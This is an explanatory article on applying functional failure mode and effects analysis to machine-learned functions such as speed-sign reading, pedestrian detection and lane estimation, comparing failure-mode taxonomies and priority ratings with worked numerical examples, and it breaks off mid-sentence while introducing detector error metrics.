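# Functional FMEA of functions implemented by machine learning

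## What is a functional FMEA, and what changes when the function is learned?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out in advance how a product or process could fail. A team of engineers goes through the parts, functions or production steps and records how each could fail, what the effects would be and what could cause the failure. The team enters each failure as a row in a worksheet, then decides which failures to deal with first. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir et al., 2025) traces the method to a US military procedure of 1949. Ford brought it into carmaking in the 1970s, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), and the industry's quality standard, IATF 16949, now requires it.

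A functional FMEA starts from what a system has to do, without specifying which hardware or code does it. The rows of its worksheet concern functions such as "regulate voltage" or, in an automated car, "detect pedestrians". An engineer can explain how a circuit regulates voltage, but nobody wrote down how a camera system recognises a pedestrian, because the system learned to do it from example images. It is not obvious how much of the worksheet still applies when a function is learned.

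A capacitor can illustrate how the kinds of FMEA differ. PTC's *FMEA Types*, part of an engineering-software manual, uses one whose purpose is to regulate voltage. In a functional FMEA, the team supposes that the voltage goes unregulated and traces the effect through the rest of the circuit. In a component FMEA, the team considers how the part itself can fail, which may be open (no current passes) or shorted (current passes freely). A process FMEA covers manufacturing, so for the same capacitor it might include a bad solder joint or a part mounted the wrong way round. *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment* (Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real process FMEA for laser-cutting steel tube, in which the main failure modes were missing holes and poor cut edges.

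Engineers can begin a functional FMEA before they have chosen any parts, which is its main practical advantage. The trade publication I-Connect007 gives "no feedback" and "memory lost" as typical failure modes in a functional FMEA, compared with "resistor open" or "bearing seizure" in a component FMEA.

*Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) applies a process FMEA to the pipeline engineers use to produce a model, treating training like a production line. Its name makes it easy to confuse with a functional FMEA, which, for a function such as "detect pedestrians", examines the finished model's outputs on the road.

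### The worksheet

The US car industry has long used J1739, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, as its reference for the worksheet. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists seven steps from the standard. The example beside the first four steps is a row that Younus and colleagues adapt from a 2019 industry handbook. It covers the commutation system, which switches current between the coils of the motor that raises a car window.

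1. List each function of the item. *The commutation system carries current between pairs of coils.*
2. Identify the potential failure modes of each function. *It intermittently connects the wrong coils.*
3. Describe the effects of each failure mode and give each effect a severity. *The motor turns too slowly and with too little torque; severity 6.*
4. Identify the potential causes or mechanisms. *The body of the brush card, which holds the brushes in position, bends where it meets the carbon brush.*
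5. Rate how likely each cause is to occur.
6. Identify the current design controls, meaning whatever already prevents the cause or would reveal the cause or the failure.
7. Rate how likely those controls are to detect the failure.

For the bending brush card, a stiffness calculation could be a preventive control, and an endurance test of the motor could be a detection control.

Becker and colleagues stopped after the fourth step because they were working at the concept stage, without a specific design, so they had no controls to list and no data for the ratings. Any functional FMEA that starts this early will have the same limit, so they treat the worksheet as a document for engineers to update as the design develops.

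The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German carmakers' association VDA wrote the 2019 handbook together to replace their separate manuals. The handbook also has a seven-step scheme, which is easy to mistake for this one. Its steps are planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimization and documentation (AIAG, 2019). They cover a whole project, and the worksheet columns belong to the middle steps.

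Becker and colleagues acknowledge that FMEA relies on brainstorming to find failure modes, and they ran two other analyses alongside it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts apply guidewords such as "less than intended" or "not requested" to each function and identify which deviations could create a hazard. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they model the system as controllers in feedback loops, look for commands that would be unsafe to give or withhold in a particular situation, and then look for the causes.

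### How one level feeds the next

The same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on which level of the system the analyst is examining. Barsalou explains that, in the handbook's scheme, the team picks a focus element. The failure mode belongs to that element, the cause lies one level below it and the effect appears one level above.

In the window-lifter row the focus is the commutation system. Suppose the team now moves its attention up to the whole motor. "Torque and speed too low" was the effect; it becomes the failure mode. "Connects the wrong coils" was the failure mode; it becomes the cause. The new effect is a window that closes slowly or not at all. If the team moves down to the brush card instead, the bending becomes the failure mode and the wrong connection its effect, and the cause must come from some characteristic of the card, such as its material or thickness.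 With levels numbered upwards, the rule is:

effect at level *n* = failure mode at level *n* + 1

cause at level *n* = failure mode at level *n* − 1

By repeating this step, engineers can link a property of one small part to the behaviour of the vehicle. They can start from either end. Younus and colleagues contrast the international standard IEC 60812, where analysis starts with the components and works up, with the AIAG-VDA approach, where it starts with the system and works down.

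A function can also take its input from another function at the same level. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, report the handbook's rule that if a function's input is already wrong, the fault belongs to the preceding function and the team deals with it there. For a car that must detect pedestrians at night, the team would list a failed camera in the camera's rows and assume a proper image in the rows for "detect pedestrians".

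The chain includes only the links the team thinks of, and each link follows a single failure. Barsalou considers it a weakness that FMEA overlooks failures in which several events combine. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods and Their Integration*, likewise judge the method poorly suited to failures caused by unforeseen interactions between components.

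### From three ratings to a priority

A worksheet can run to hundreds of rows, and no team has the money or time to act on all of them. The team therefore rates each row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Severity is 10 when the effect could endanger someone without warning and 1 when the customer would hardly notice. Occurrence is higher when the cause is more frequent. Detection is higher when the controls are less likely to catch the failure, and a 10 means they will probably miss it.

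The traditional way to combine them is the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

It runs from 1 to 1,000, and teams start with the highest numbers. The trouble is that multiplication gives the three ratings equal weight, so good detection can cancel out a lethal effect. Barsalou's examples show how far the number can mislead, and what the replacement does with the same ratings:

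| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 | High |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 40 | Low |

One of the two rows with an RPN of 120 describes a threat to life that the controls would probably detect, and the other describes a nuisance that they would probably miss.

AIAG and VDA replaced the RPN with Action Priority in 2019. The team does no arithmetic and looks up its combination of ratings in a table that gives most weight to severity, less to occurrence and least to detection. The table assigns each combination a priority of High, Medium or Low, which ranks actions but does not measure risk. For a High row, the team must improve the design or its controls, or record a strong justification for not doing so. For a Medium row, it should do one or the other, and a Low row requires neither.

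The two methods disagree in practice as well as in constructed cases. Komatina, Marinković and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing PFMEA Decision-Making*, studied a supplier that sews leather upholstery for cars and found a High-priority failure mode with a lower RPN than a Medium-priority one. It is less clear whether the table saves work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and compared the table with a rule of acting on every RPN of 100 or more. The number of required actions stayed the same if teams acted on High and Medium rows, and fell only if they acted on High rows alone. The ratings came from statistical software, not real worksheets, so a given company's count may well differ.

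SAE International's revision of J1739, *J1739_202101* (2021), also introduced Action Priority, though Barsalou notes that users may still choose the RPN. It added a supplement on monitoring and system response, with its own ratings for frequency and monitoring. The supplement suits failures that a vehicle must detect while someone is driving it. The current edition, SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), dates from June 2026 and leaves the 2021 text in force.

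Neither method improves the ratings that go into it. In the laser-cutting case, Oancea and colleagues report that 4% of the rows were High and 29% Medium before the team changed the process, and that every row was Low afterwards. The changes included standard cutting parameters and better inspection, but the later figures came from re-rating the rows, so they are only as reliable as the evidence behind the new ratings.

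### What a learned function is

A learned function gets its input-output behaviour from training on data. For example, when a pedestrian crosses the road at night ahead of an automated car, a camera image goes into a neural network, which should output a box around the person with the label "pedestrian". The network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps with a very large number of adjustable values. To train it, engineers collect images in which people have drawn and labelled such boxes. For each image, a program compares the network's output with the human label and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the engineers fix the values and install the network in the car.

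The error shrinks but does not disappear. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that perception systems built this way "will never be perfect" and that system designers must take that into account. Some of the error comes from the image itself, since a distant figure in poor light can be ambiguous to any observer. The rest comes from the learning, because training examples have gaps and training tends to favor accuracy on common cases over rare ones. A network can therefore be expected to make some errors on the road even when nothing in it has broken.

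The other change is that nobody assigned a job to any particular value inside the network, whereas someone designed the brush card to hold a brush. Training set all the values together, based on the network's final output. In the *ML FMEA Transcript* (2025) from Torc, a developer of self-driving trucks, Paul Schmitt calls such models black boxes and says that most safety analysis of software depends on the software being highly deterministic. Determinism may not be quite the right word, since a network with fixed values normally gives the same output for the same image. The difficulty is that engineers cannot tell from those values what the network will do with an image they have not tried.

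Functional FMEA assumes that someone has stated what the function should do, that it divides into smaller functions, and that its failures can be counted. These assumptions are harder to meet when the function is learned.

An output is a failure only relative to a stated intent. Campean and colleagues cite an engineers' maxim that failure modes are "measured in the same unit as the function", and conclude that a team must specify a function, at least to the point of having quantitative requirements, before it can analyse the failures properly. This is easy for a voltage regulator, because one that should hold 5 volts and delivers 4 is one volt out. For "detect pedestrians", a team can require the car, for instance, to report anyone on the road within a certain distance, but it cannot write down which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian. The National Academies' report describes the same difficulty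 with cars in images, and notes that the data take the place of the missing rule. Since nobody can collect every possible input, the data are always an incomplete specification. The function column can therefore hold a clear sentence whose exact meaning depends on a set of labelled examples.

Chaining the levels of an FMEA depends on a hierarchy of sub-functions. Shefa and Topcu's generic procedure starts with a detailed breakdown of the system's functions and later looks for causes at the level of parts. The chaining still works above the pedestrian detector, where a planning function uses the detections, the brakes carry out the plan, and the car stops or fails to stop. Below the detector there are layers and values, but no smaller functions that a designer put there, so there are no ready-made failure modes to enter as causes.

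The occurrence rating depends on how often a failure happens. A maker of window motors can estimate from tests and returns how many brush cards in a thousand will bend, but engineers disagree about whether a learned function has a failure rate. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, told a mailing list of safety engineers that the committees drafting joint guidance on machine learning in aircraft were divided over whether a model has failure modes and failure rates, much as engineers had earlier divided over ordinary software. The European aviation regulator, EASA, accepts that learned models have both, which Pai thinks contradicts its position that software has neither. The doubt arises because a model does not wear out and will normally get the same image wrong every time, so any failure rate depends on how often the car meets images of that sort. The same detector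 could have one rate on lit streets and a much higher one on unlit roads.

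## Do the standard failure modes fit a learned function that outputs a label or a number?

After stating a function, a team lists the ways it can fail in the next column of the worksheet. Teams usually start from a standard list of failure modes and check whether each could apply to the function. The 2019 AIAG-VDA handbook lists seven failure modes.

Computing has older lists of failure modes. *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) uses five guidewords for SHARD, a method that resembles HAZOP but follows the flow of information through a software design. In 2004, Avizienis and colleagues classified the failures of computing systems by content (what the output is) and timing (when it arrives), with separate classes for service that halts or becomes erratic. Campean and colleagues consider this scheme the most comprehensive and compare the handbook's list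 with it. The three lists correspond roughly as follows.

| What happens at the output | AIAG-VDA | SHARD | Avizienis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comes when it should | No function | Omission | Halt |
| Something comes when it should not | Unintended function | Commission | Erratic (nearest) |
| It starts and stops | Intermittent function | Omission, repeated | Erratic |
| There is too little of it | Partial function | Value | Content |
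| There is too much of it | Exceeding function | Value | Content |
| It gets worse over time | Degraded function | No entry | No entry |
| It comes too late | Delayed function | Late | Late timing |
| It comes too early | No entry | Early | Early timing |
| It is simply wrong | No entry | Value | Content |

The last row matters most for a learned function. Most of the handbook's modes describe how much of a function the system delivers and how steadily, which suits torque or voltage. They fit less well when a sign reader reports 80 km/h at a 50 km/h sign, because the output is wrong rather than insufficient. SHARD covers this failure with its "value" prompt, but has no prompt for a function that slowly gets worse.

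None of these lists is definitive. Williams (2021), in *FMEA described is suitable for Functional FMEA only*, objected that the failure modes in a draft of RAAML, a modelling language for risk analysis, were all functional, were one taxonomy among several, and would not suit a component FMEA. The working group replied that the language supports both kinds of FMEA and promised to explain this in the text, but it did not address the point about other taxonomies. AIAG and VDA say that their list of seven modes can be extended. Campean and colleagues mention a list of 29 software failure modes, but prefer the handbook's list because engineers can work through it quickly, before anyone has chosen a design.

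### What changes when the output is a category

Campean and colleagues found that nobody had checked whether the handbook's list, or any other, would cover a whole system with AI components. They start by defining a function as a change from one state to another, with both states described by measurable attributes, including time. A window motor raises a lowered window. A sign reader takes an image containing a speed limit and outputs a speed limit that the cruise control can use. The function fails when the input is correct but the output doesn't meet its specification. The definition doesn't specify how the change happens, so it fits a neural network as well as a motor.

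The possible failure modes depend on whether a continuous or a categorical variable measures the output. A continuous variable, such as torque or distance, takes any value in a range. A categorical variable takes one of a fixed set of values, such as yes or no, or the types of road sign. Flows of energy and material are mostly continuous. Flows of information are mostly categorical, at least while the team is describing functions at a high level.

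All seven failure modes make sense for a continuous output. The team sets a limit on one side or both and asks how the output could cross it. Torque, for example, can fall short (partial), overshoot (exceeding) or drop a little further every month (degraded). Categorical outputs have no such scale, so reporting "give way" instead of "stop" can't be described as falling slightly short or going slightly over. Campean and colleagues therefore remove "degraded" and "exceeding" for categorical outputs. They reason that degraded information is the same as an incorrect value, which they have already put under "partial function".

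The reasoning is sound for a single output, but "partial function" is an awkward category for a misread sign. The handbook describes partial function as a loss of performance, so the term suggests that some of the function survived. "Wrong value" would be clearer in a worksheet. The removal also depends on looking only at the final label. A typical classifier calculates a continuous score for each category and reports the category with the highest score, which can fall for a long time before the label changes. If the planning software reads the score as well as the label, the score is also an output, and all the continuous modes apply to it.

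For categorical outputs, Campean and colleagues translate the content-and-timing scheme into the handbook's terms like this:

| Content | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No failure | Unintended or early function | No function or intermittent function |
| Incorrect | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
| None | No function | No function | No function |

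"Early function" is their addition. Under the original seven modes, a correct category that arrives too soon would count as an unintended function. A continuous output that rises too soon could be unintended if the function should have been off, or intermittent if the rise is a temporary step above the current level. Two teams could easily classify the same event differently. A separate mode removes the ambiguity and prompts engineers to consider early outputs, as SHARD had done for two decades.

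It is less clear which failure mode belongs in the cell for a correct value that arrives late. Campean and colleagues would call it intermittent if the system can make up the delay, and no function if the delay is serious. But the team then has to judge the effect while still naming the failure mode, which they advise against because it can bias the judgement of effects. To avoid this, they grade delays in the requirement beforehand. A requirement might accept results within 50 milliseconds, tolerate them up to 200 and treat anything later as missing. Oddly, the grid has no place for the handbook's own "delayed function", even though Campean and colleagues use it in their case study.

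### Reading a speed-limit sign

The case study is an adaptive cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed to them. Some manufacturers already sell this feature, and Campean and colleagues cite two common complaints. Cars brake harshly because the system has read too low a limit, or they exceed the speed limit because it has missed a sign.

A camera turns the scene into a digital image. An AI module, typically a neural network, finds the signs in it, classifies them and tracks them from one image to the next. The module outputs the speed limit, which is a category drawn from the limits that exist in that country, and the distance in metres to where the limit starts, which is a continuous variable. The module must finish processing one image before the next arrives, so its processing time, though not an output, indicates whether the function is early or delayed.

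Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is 80 metres from a 50 km/h sign. The camera takes an image every 50 milliseconds, and the cruise control expects a result between 20 and 50 milliseconds after each one. With invented values, the extended list gives:

| Failure mode | Speed limit (correct: 50 km/h) | Distance (correct: 80 m) | Processing time (allowed: 20–50 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
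| No function | Nothing | Nothing | No result |
| Partial | 80 km/h | 55 m | 30 ms |
| Degraded | Does not apply | 78 m in a new car, 70 m two years later | 30 ms |
| Intermittent | 50, nothing, 50, nothing | 80 m, nothing, 78 m, nothing | 30 ms when there is a result |
| Unintended | 50 km/h where there is no sign | 80 m to a sign that does not exist | 30 ms |
| Exceeding | Does not apply | 110 m | 30 ms |
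| Delayed | 50 km/h | 80 m | 90 ms |
| Early | 50 km/h | 80 m | 5 ms, while the cruise control is still reading the previous result |

Campean and colleagues conclude that the categories "have worked well", but theirs was a desk exercise that deliberately assumed no particular design and involved no trained network. It shows that engineers can assign a category to each failure they think of, but not whether a real sign reader fails in these ways or whether two teams working separately would choose the same categories.

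The example also shows a weakness in the rule for categories. At a 50 km/h sign, readings of 30 km/h and 80 km/h both count as "partial function", but the first makes the car brake hard and the second makes it speed. Those are the two complaints that motivated the study. Speed limits are ordered categories, so a reading can be too high or too low, and a team would lose useful information by merging the two errors. For signs without an order, such as "no entry" and "roadworks", the team can still record which sign the function mistakes for which.

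### Do the two outputs fail independently?

Campean and colleagues analyse the speed limit and the distance separately, then combine the two sets of failure modes. They justify this by treating the outputs as independent, meaning that the distance can be correct even when the speed limit is wrong. They add that if the failures do depend on each other, the team should account for the correlation.

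In the table's rows for "no function" and "unintended function", the outputs normally fail together. A module that misses the sign has no distance to report, and a module that detects a sign where there is none outputs a false distance along with the false limit.

Wrong values are a better case for independence, since a module can misread a sign and still locate it correctly. But errors that can occur separately may still be correlated, and a small, dirty or badly lit sign is hard both to read and to locate. Suppose each output is wrong for 2% of signs. If the errors were statistically independent, both outputs would be wrong for 4 signs in 10,000. If half of the misread signs also had a wrong distance, both would be wrong for 100 in 10,000. The two outputs may also come from shared layers of one network, which would give their errors more causes in common.

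A long enough delay also makes a correct distance wrong. At 20 metres per second, a result that takes 90 milliseconds is 1.8 metres out of date when it arrives. After a two-second stall, the error would be 40 metres, half the original distance to the sign. The team then has to decide whether to record a delayed function, an exceeding function or both.

### Does machine learning have failure modes of its own?

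All these modes come from lists that either predate neural networks in cars or don't treat them specially. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, asked whether machine learning needs new failure modes. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for safety when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, requires analyses such as FMEA.

Their answer depends on the difference between a fault and a failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that standards use these words inconsistently. Under the definitions it adopts, a failure is the loss of a required function or performance outside specified limits, and a fault is something that can produce a failure when the system encounters it. Salay and colleagues accept that machine learning has faults of its own, which can lie in the network's layout, the learning algorithm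 or the training set. Other supposed examples are ordinary faults. If a neuron in a working network randomly changes its connections, the fault is in the software that runs the network.

They argue that a fault of any kind can only raise the error rate of the finished component, so it leads to one type of failure, "an incorrect output for some input". Most failures of conventional software take the same form, so they conclude that the failure analysis of a learned component is no different and that the standard's existing advice applies. They would add to the standard a requirement for fault-finding tools suited to machine learning.

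Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, take the opposite view and call these failure modes "meaningfully different" from those of traditional software. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as a failure mode. Kumar and colleagues include attacks on algorithms and data as well as failures without an attacker. If someone tampers with training images so that a network reports a stop sign as a speed limit, an FMEA team would record the tampering as a cause and the wrong sign value as the failure mode, and that failure mode was already in the lists.

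A better objection accepts that every failure is an incorrect output. If that were the only failure mode, each learned function would have a single worksheet row, and the team couldn't fill in its effect. An incorrect output from a pedestrian detector might make the car brake when nobody is there, or it might make the car hit someone. The broad category was enough for Salay and colleagues, who were looking for gaps in a standard, but it is too broad for a worksheet. Conventional software has the same problem, which is why SHARD divides incorrect outputs into five kinds. The argument from Salay and colleagues therefore supports using the existing guidewords on learned functions and gives no reason to drop them.

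Researchers have since made finer divisions. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) separates "mis-detection", where a camera-based detector fails to find an object, from "mis-classification", where it finds the object but labels it wrongly. It also lets designers add an "unknown failure mode" to any list, which makes the list nominally complete but gives an analyst as little information as "incorrect output" does. Smith, Denney and Pai, in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, sort learned components by how they can contribute to hazards. In 2019, according to *Introducing the ML FMEA*, Salay and colleagues applied an FMEA to a classification model.

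Even "no function" needs two rows when the output can be "nothing there", one for a detector that stops sending results and one for a working detector that misses an object. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) examines an aircraft system that looks for No Entry signs at airports and alerts the crew. An earlier safety analysis had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai notes that the alert can also be missing when all the equipment is working but the detector fails to recognise the sign, and classes this as a malfunction. A simple timer can detect that results have stopped, but it can't detect a missed sign, because the detector sends the same result as it would on an empty taxiway.

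Pai's system collects the results from 12 images and confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. A miss in one image is an error by the network, but the component fails only if the network misses the sign in at least seven of the 12. If a team writes only "misses sign", the reader can't tell which of these events it means.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) takes this further for cars. Czarnecki had earlier argued, with two others, for a single type of failure. The later paper is compatible with that position because it still concerns incorrect outputs, but it describes them by their size and pattern over time. One missed detection may do no harm, because the car can brake harder a moment later, but repeated misses as the car approaches an obstacle can cause a collision.

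They modelled a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second and interrupted its braking, as missed detections might. If the interruptions added up to less than 1.97 seconds, there was no crash. Two interruptions totalling 4 seconds produced the same impact speed, 6 metres per second, as one interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. An intermittent detector failure can therefore be harmless or as bad as a continuous one, depending on how long the gaps last and when they occur. This makes it hard to separate "intermittent function" from "no function" for a detector, so the FMEA entry should state a duration.

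### What "degraded" can mean for a label

A single label cannot be slightly degraded, but the share of correct labels over thousands of images can fall. The handbook describes degraded function as a loss of performance over time, which seems to cover such a fall, though the description is hard to apply to a trained network because the network does not wear out.

Its probability of failure can change all the same. Pai defines it by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

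P(failure) = Σ w(*x*) × P(*x*)

Here P(*x*) is the probability of meeting input *x*, and w(*x*) is 1 if the model's output for *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right. Training determines w, but P depends on where and when people drive.

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians on lit roads and 10% on unlit roads. If a tenth of the pedestrians it meets are on unlit roads, it misses 1.9% overall. If that share rises to four tenths in winter, it misses 4.6%. These percentages are invented, but in general a change in operating conditions can make performance much worse without any change in the network.

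Covariate drift is a change in the inputs. Concept drift is a change in the correct answer to the same input, as would happen if a country gave an existing road sign a new meaning. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists both among the mechanisms by which AI components fail. In an FMEA worksheet, a mechanism belongs in the cause column, and the failure mode would be the resulting fall in accuracy.

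Pan and colleagues also insist that a reliability claim specify a period and operating conditions, and they treat the evidence for it as valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. A "degraded" row needs the same details. "Detect pedestrians" is too vague for degradation to be measured, but the requirement could instead be "detect at least 99% of pedestrians within 60 metres on unlit roads, measured every three months". The percentage is a continuous variable, so by the reasoning of Campean and colleagues, "degraded" becomes a valid failure mode again.

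Some losses of accuracy over time don't fit the "degraded" failure mode. If the camera's lens slowly clouds over, the detector's results get worse, but the handbook's rule about wrong inputs puts the failure in the camera's rows. A software update can also make a network worse on some inputs, but that loss comes all at once with the new version, so "degraded" would be a misleading name for it. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair and call for new tests of whatever the change affects.

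If a detector has always been poor in the dark, it is clearer to enter an omission and state the condition, as in "misses pedestrians on unlit roads". "Degraded at night" would suggest a decline that never happened. The handbook's "partial function" is closer, because it describes a loss of performance without reference to time, but Campean and colleagues use that term for wrong labels. A rising miss rate on the same roads would have its own row, as a degradation. Engineers can test for the constant weakness before the car goes on sale, but they can find the rising rate only by comparing results over time.

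## What are the failure modes of "detect pedestrians" and "estimate lane geometry"?

The sign reader outputs one category and one distance. "Detect pedestrians" outputs a list that may be empty or have thirty entries, each with a class, position, speed, and direction of motion. "Estimate lane geometry" outputs a curve. Both outputs change with every camera image, perhaps 20 times a second.

When the detector outputs a list of pedestrians, an analyst has to match entries to people before naming the error. Suppose two people stand ahead of the car and the list has two entries, one of which is a few metres from the nearer person. If that entry belongs to the nearer person, the detector has put the person in the wrong place. If it belongs to nobody, the detector has missed one person and reported another who isn't there.

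A lane has no entries to match, but its errors change with distance. Near the car, three numbers describe the middle of the lane reasonably well:

*y*(*x*) = offset + heading × *x* + ½ × curvature × *x*²

Here *x* is the distance ahead, *y* is how far the middle of the lane lies to one side, and heading is the angle between the car and the lane in radians. An offset error of 0.3 metres shifts the estimated lane by 0.3 metres at every distance. A heading error of one degree shifts it by 0.9 metres at 50 metres ahead, and the shift from a curvature error grows with the square of the distance. Errors in opposite directions can cancel at 20 metres and still put the car in the wrong place at 50 metres.

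### Guidewords for perception

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, revised the guidewords of HAZOP for outputs like these. They started from the original list, which came from the chemical industry. They thought SHARD too narrow, because it implicitly assumes simple data such as single numbers. They left out "before" and "after", since they cared about what is in the car's model of its surroundings and not about the order in which it got there, and they added "intermittent". That gave ten guidewords:

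| Guideword | Meaning for a perception system |
|---|---|
| No or not | It fails to identify a relevant element of the scene |
| More | It identifies more elements than are relevant |
| Less | It identifies fewer elements than are relevant |
| As well as | It identifies an element that is not there |
| Part of | It fails to identify an element that is there |
| Other than / instead | It classifies an element wrongly, such as a pedestrian as a static object |
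| Reverse | It gives a value the wrong sign, so a pedestrian who is walking away seems to approach |
| Early | It identifies an object earlier than safe behaviour requires, and may trigger a needless response |
| Late | It identifies an object later than safe behaviour requires |
| Intermittent | It identifies an element in some images but not in others, or keeps changing its class |

"No or not" and "part of" have nearly the same meaning for these functions, and "less" is the same omission repeated. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge this overlap and another between "more" and "as well as". They suggest that experience might reduce all five guide words to "false negative" and "false positive", though "more" and "less" could remain useful when a system miscounts objects of one class. They illustrate both "no or not" and "part of" with the same picture, in which a detector misses three pedestrians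 at a level crossing, one partly hidden by another person and two by trees. An FMEA should list this omission in a single row so that the team doesn't rate the same failure two or three times.

They added the guideword "intermittent" because perception systems are known to find an object, lose it and find it again. They concede that this could be a special case of "no or not", but a separate guideword makes analysts think of it. Their example is the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which the software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian.

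The other examples also come from real systems. Software for detecting the painted centre lines of airport taxiways also detected the joints in the concrete ("more"). A Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck ("as well as"), and a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light ("other than"). It is hard to see why the cloud and the moon get different guidewords, since in both cases the car mistook something in the sky for an object on the road. The moon is a misclassified object only if the team regards it as part of the scene. Otherwise the car has added a traffic light that isn't there, just as it added the truck, and "as well as" fits both cases.

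Molloy and McDermid were designing a HAZOP, but their guidewords can also serve as failure modes in a functional FMEA, because each deviation describes an output that departs from the intention. "More" and "less" are ambiguous, though. In the table above they refer to the number of objects, but in the worked analyses of cruise control they refer to the size of a quantity, as when the system reports a greater distance than the real one. "Too many" and "too far" would be clearer in a worksheet.

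### The failure modes of "detect pedestrians"

Suppose a person 40 metres ahead is crossing the road from left to right at 1.5 metres per second. With invented values, the failure-mode column could contain:

| Failure mode | What the list contains | Nearest guideword |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | No entry for the person | No or not |
| Invented | An extra entry at 25 m, where the road is empty | As well as |
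| Misclassified | The person, labelled as a post | Other than |
| Misplaced | The person at 48 m | None |
| Wrong direction of motion | The person, walking from right to left | Reverse |
| Late | No entry until the person is 15 m away | Late |
| Flickering | An entry in some images and not in others | Intermittent |
| Two merged into one | One entry for two people walking side by side | Less |

No guideword in the revised list covers "misplaced" because the list deals mainly with whether an element is present and what it is. A team could use "more" and "less" in their numerical sense for errors in distance, but would still need a way to record errors to the left or right.

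"Wrong direction of motion" is broader than "reverse". If the system reports that a pedestrian crossing the road is walking along the kerb, the direction is wrong by 90 degrees but not reversed.

"Late" here means that the person first appears in the list too late, even though every list arrives on time. The team can judge this only if the requirement specifies when the person should first appear. "Early" is not in the column because detecting a real pedestrian sooner than necessary is hard to call a failure.

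"Two merged into one" should have a separate row from a missed person because it still produces an entry in roughly the right place. The thesis *Between environmental perception and decision-making* points out that whether any of these failures is hazardous depends on the rest of the system and on the driving situation.

"Unfamiliar input" does not belong in the column because it is a cause. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* lists a similar item, an "out-of-distribution sample", as a failure mode of the detection module, but separates it from the failure modes of the module's output.

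### The failure modes of "estimate lane geometry"

Molloy and McDermid divide the perception needed for lane centring into six parameters: the drivable area, the lane markings, the car's position in the lane, its angle to the lane, and the current and predicted curvature. They apply the guide words "not" and "intermittent" to all six, "more" and "less" to the markings and both curvatures, and "reverse" only to the curvatures. The only guide word for a wrong value of the car's position is "other than", so estimates too far to the left and too far to the right are in the same row.

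None of the six has a row for "early" or "late". Those guidewords appear only in the analyses of emergency braking and collision warning. This is a gap because a lane estimate goes out of date as the car moves.

For the column below, suppose a car enters a motorway bend at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The lanes are 3.5 metres wide, and the bend has a radius of 500 metres, which is a curvature of 0.002 per metre.

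| Failure mode | What the output contains | Nearest guideword |
|---|---|---|
| No lane | No curve | No or not |
| Neighbouring lane | A curve of the right shape, 3.5 m to one side | Other than |
| False line | A lane boundary that follows a joint in the concrete | More, or other than |
| Biased curvature | 0.0015 per metre in every image | Less |
| Frozen | The straight lane from before the bend, repeated | None |
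| Delayed | The right curve, 0.2 seconds old | Late |

The biased curvature estimate shifts the middle of the lane by 0.6 metres at a distance of 50 metres. Averaging over several images doesn't remove this error, because it has the same direction in every image. Estimating the neighbouring lane by mistake is harder to notice than the size of the error suggests, because the estimate has the shape and width of a real lane.

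"Frozen" and "delayed" are separate failure modes because they behave differently over time. A delayed curve is always the same age, here 0.2 seconds. The car travels only 6 metres in that time, over which this bend moves the lane sideways by about 4 centimetres. A frozen curve keeps getting older, so if the car follows a frozen straight line into the bend, it is 0.9 metres off after one second and 3.6 metres off, more than a lane width, after two. "No or not" doesn't describe a frozen curve either, since a complete result still arrives after every image.

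A trained network with fixed weights cannot easily freeze by itself while its input is changing. If the output is frozen because the camera is repeating an old image, the failure belongs in the camera's rows. The software around the network may also be reusing the last good estimate because the network has found no lane. In that case, the frozen curve is an output of "estimate lane geometry", and the column should include it.

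### What researchers measure instead

Researchers who build object detectors have their own list of errors, each defined by a threshold. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox that researchers still use, compares the boxes a detector draws in an image with boxes that people have drawn. It measures agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

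Take a pedestrian whose box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. If the detector's box has the same size but lies 10 pixels to one side, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. At 20 pixels to one side it falls to 0.33. With the usual thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1, the main error types are:

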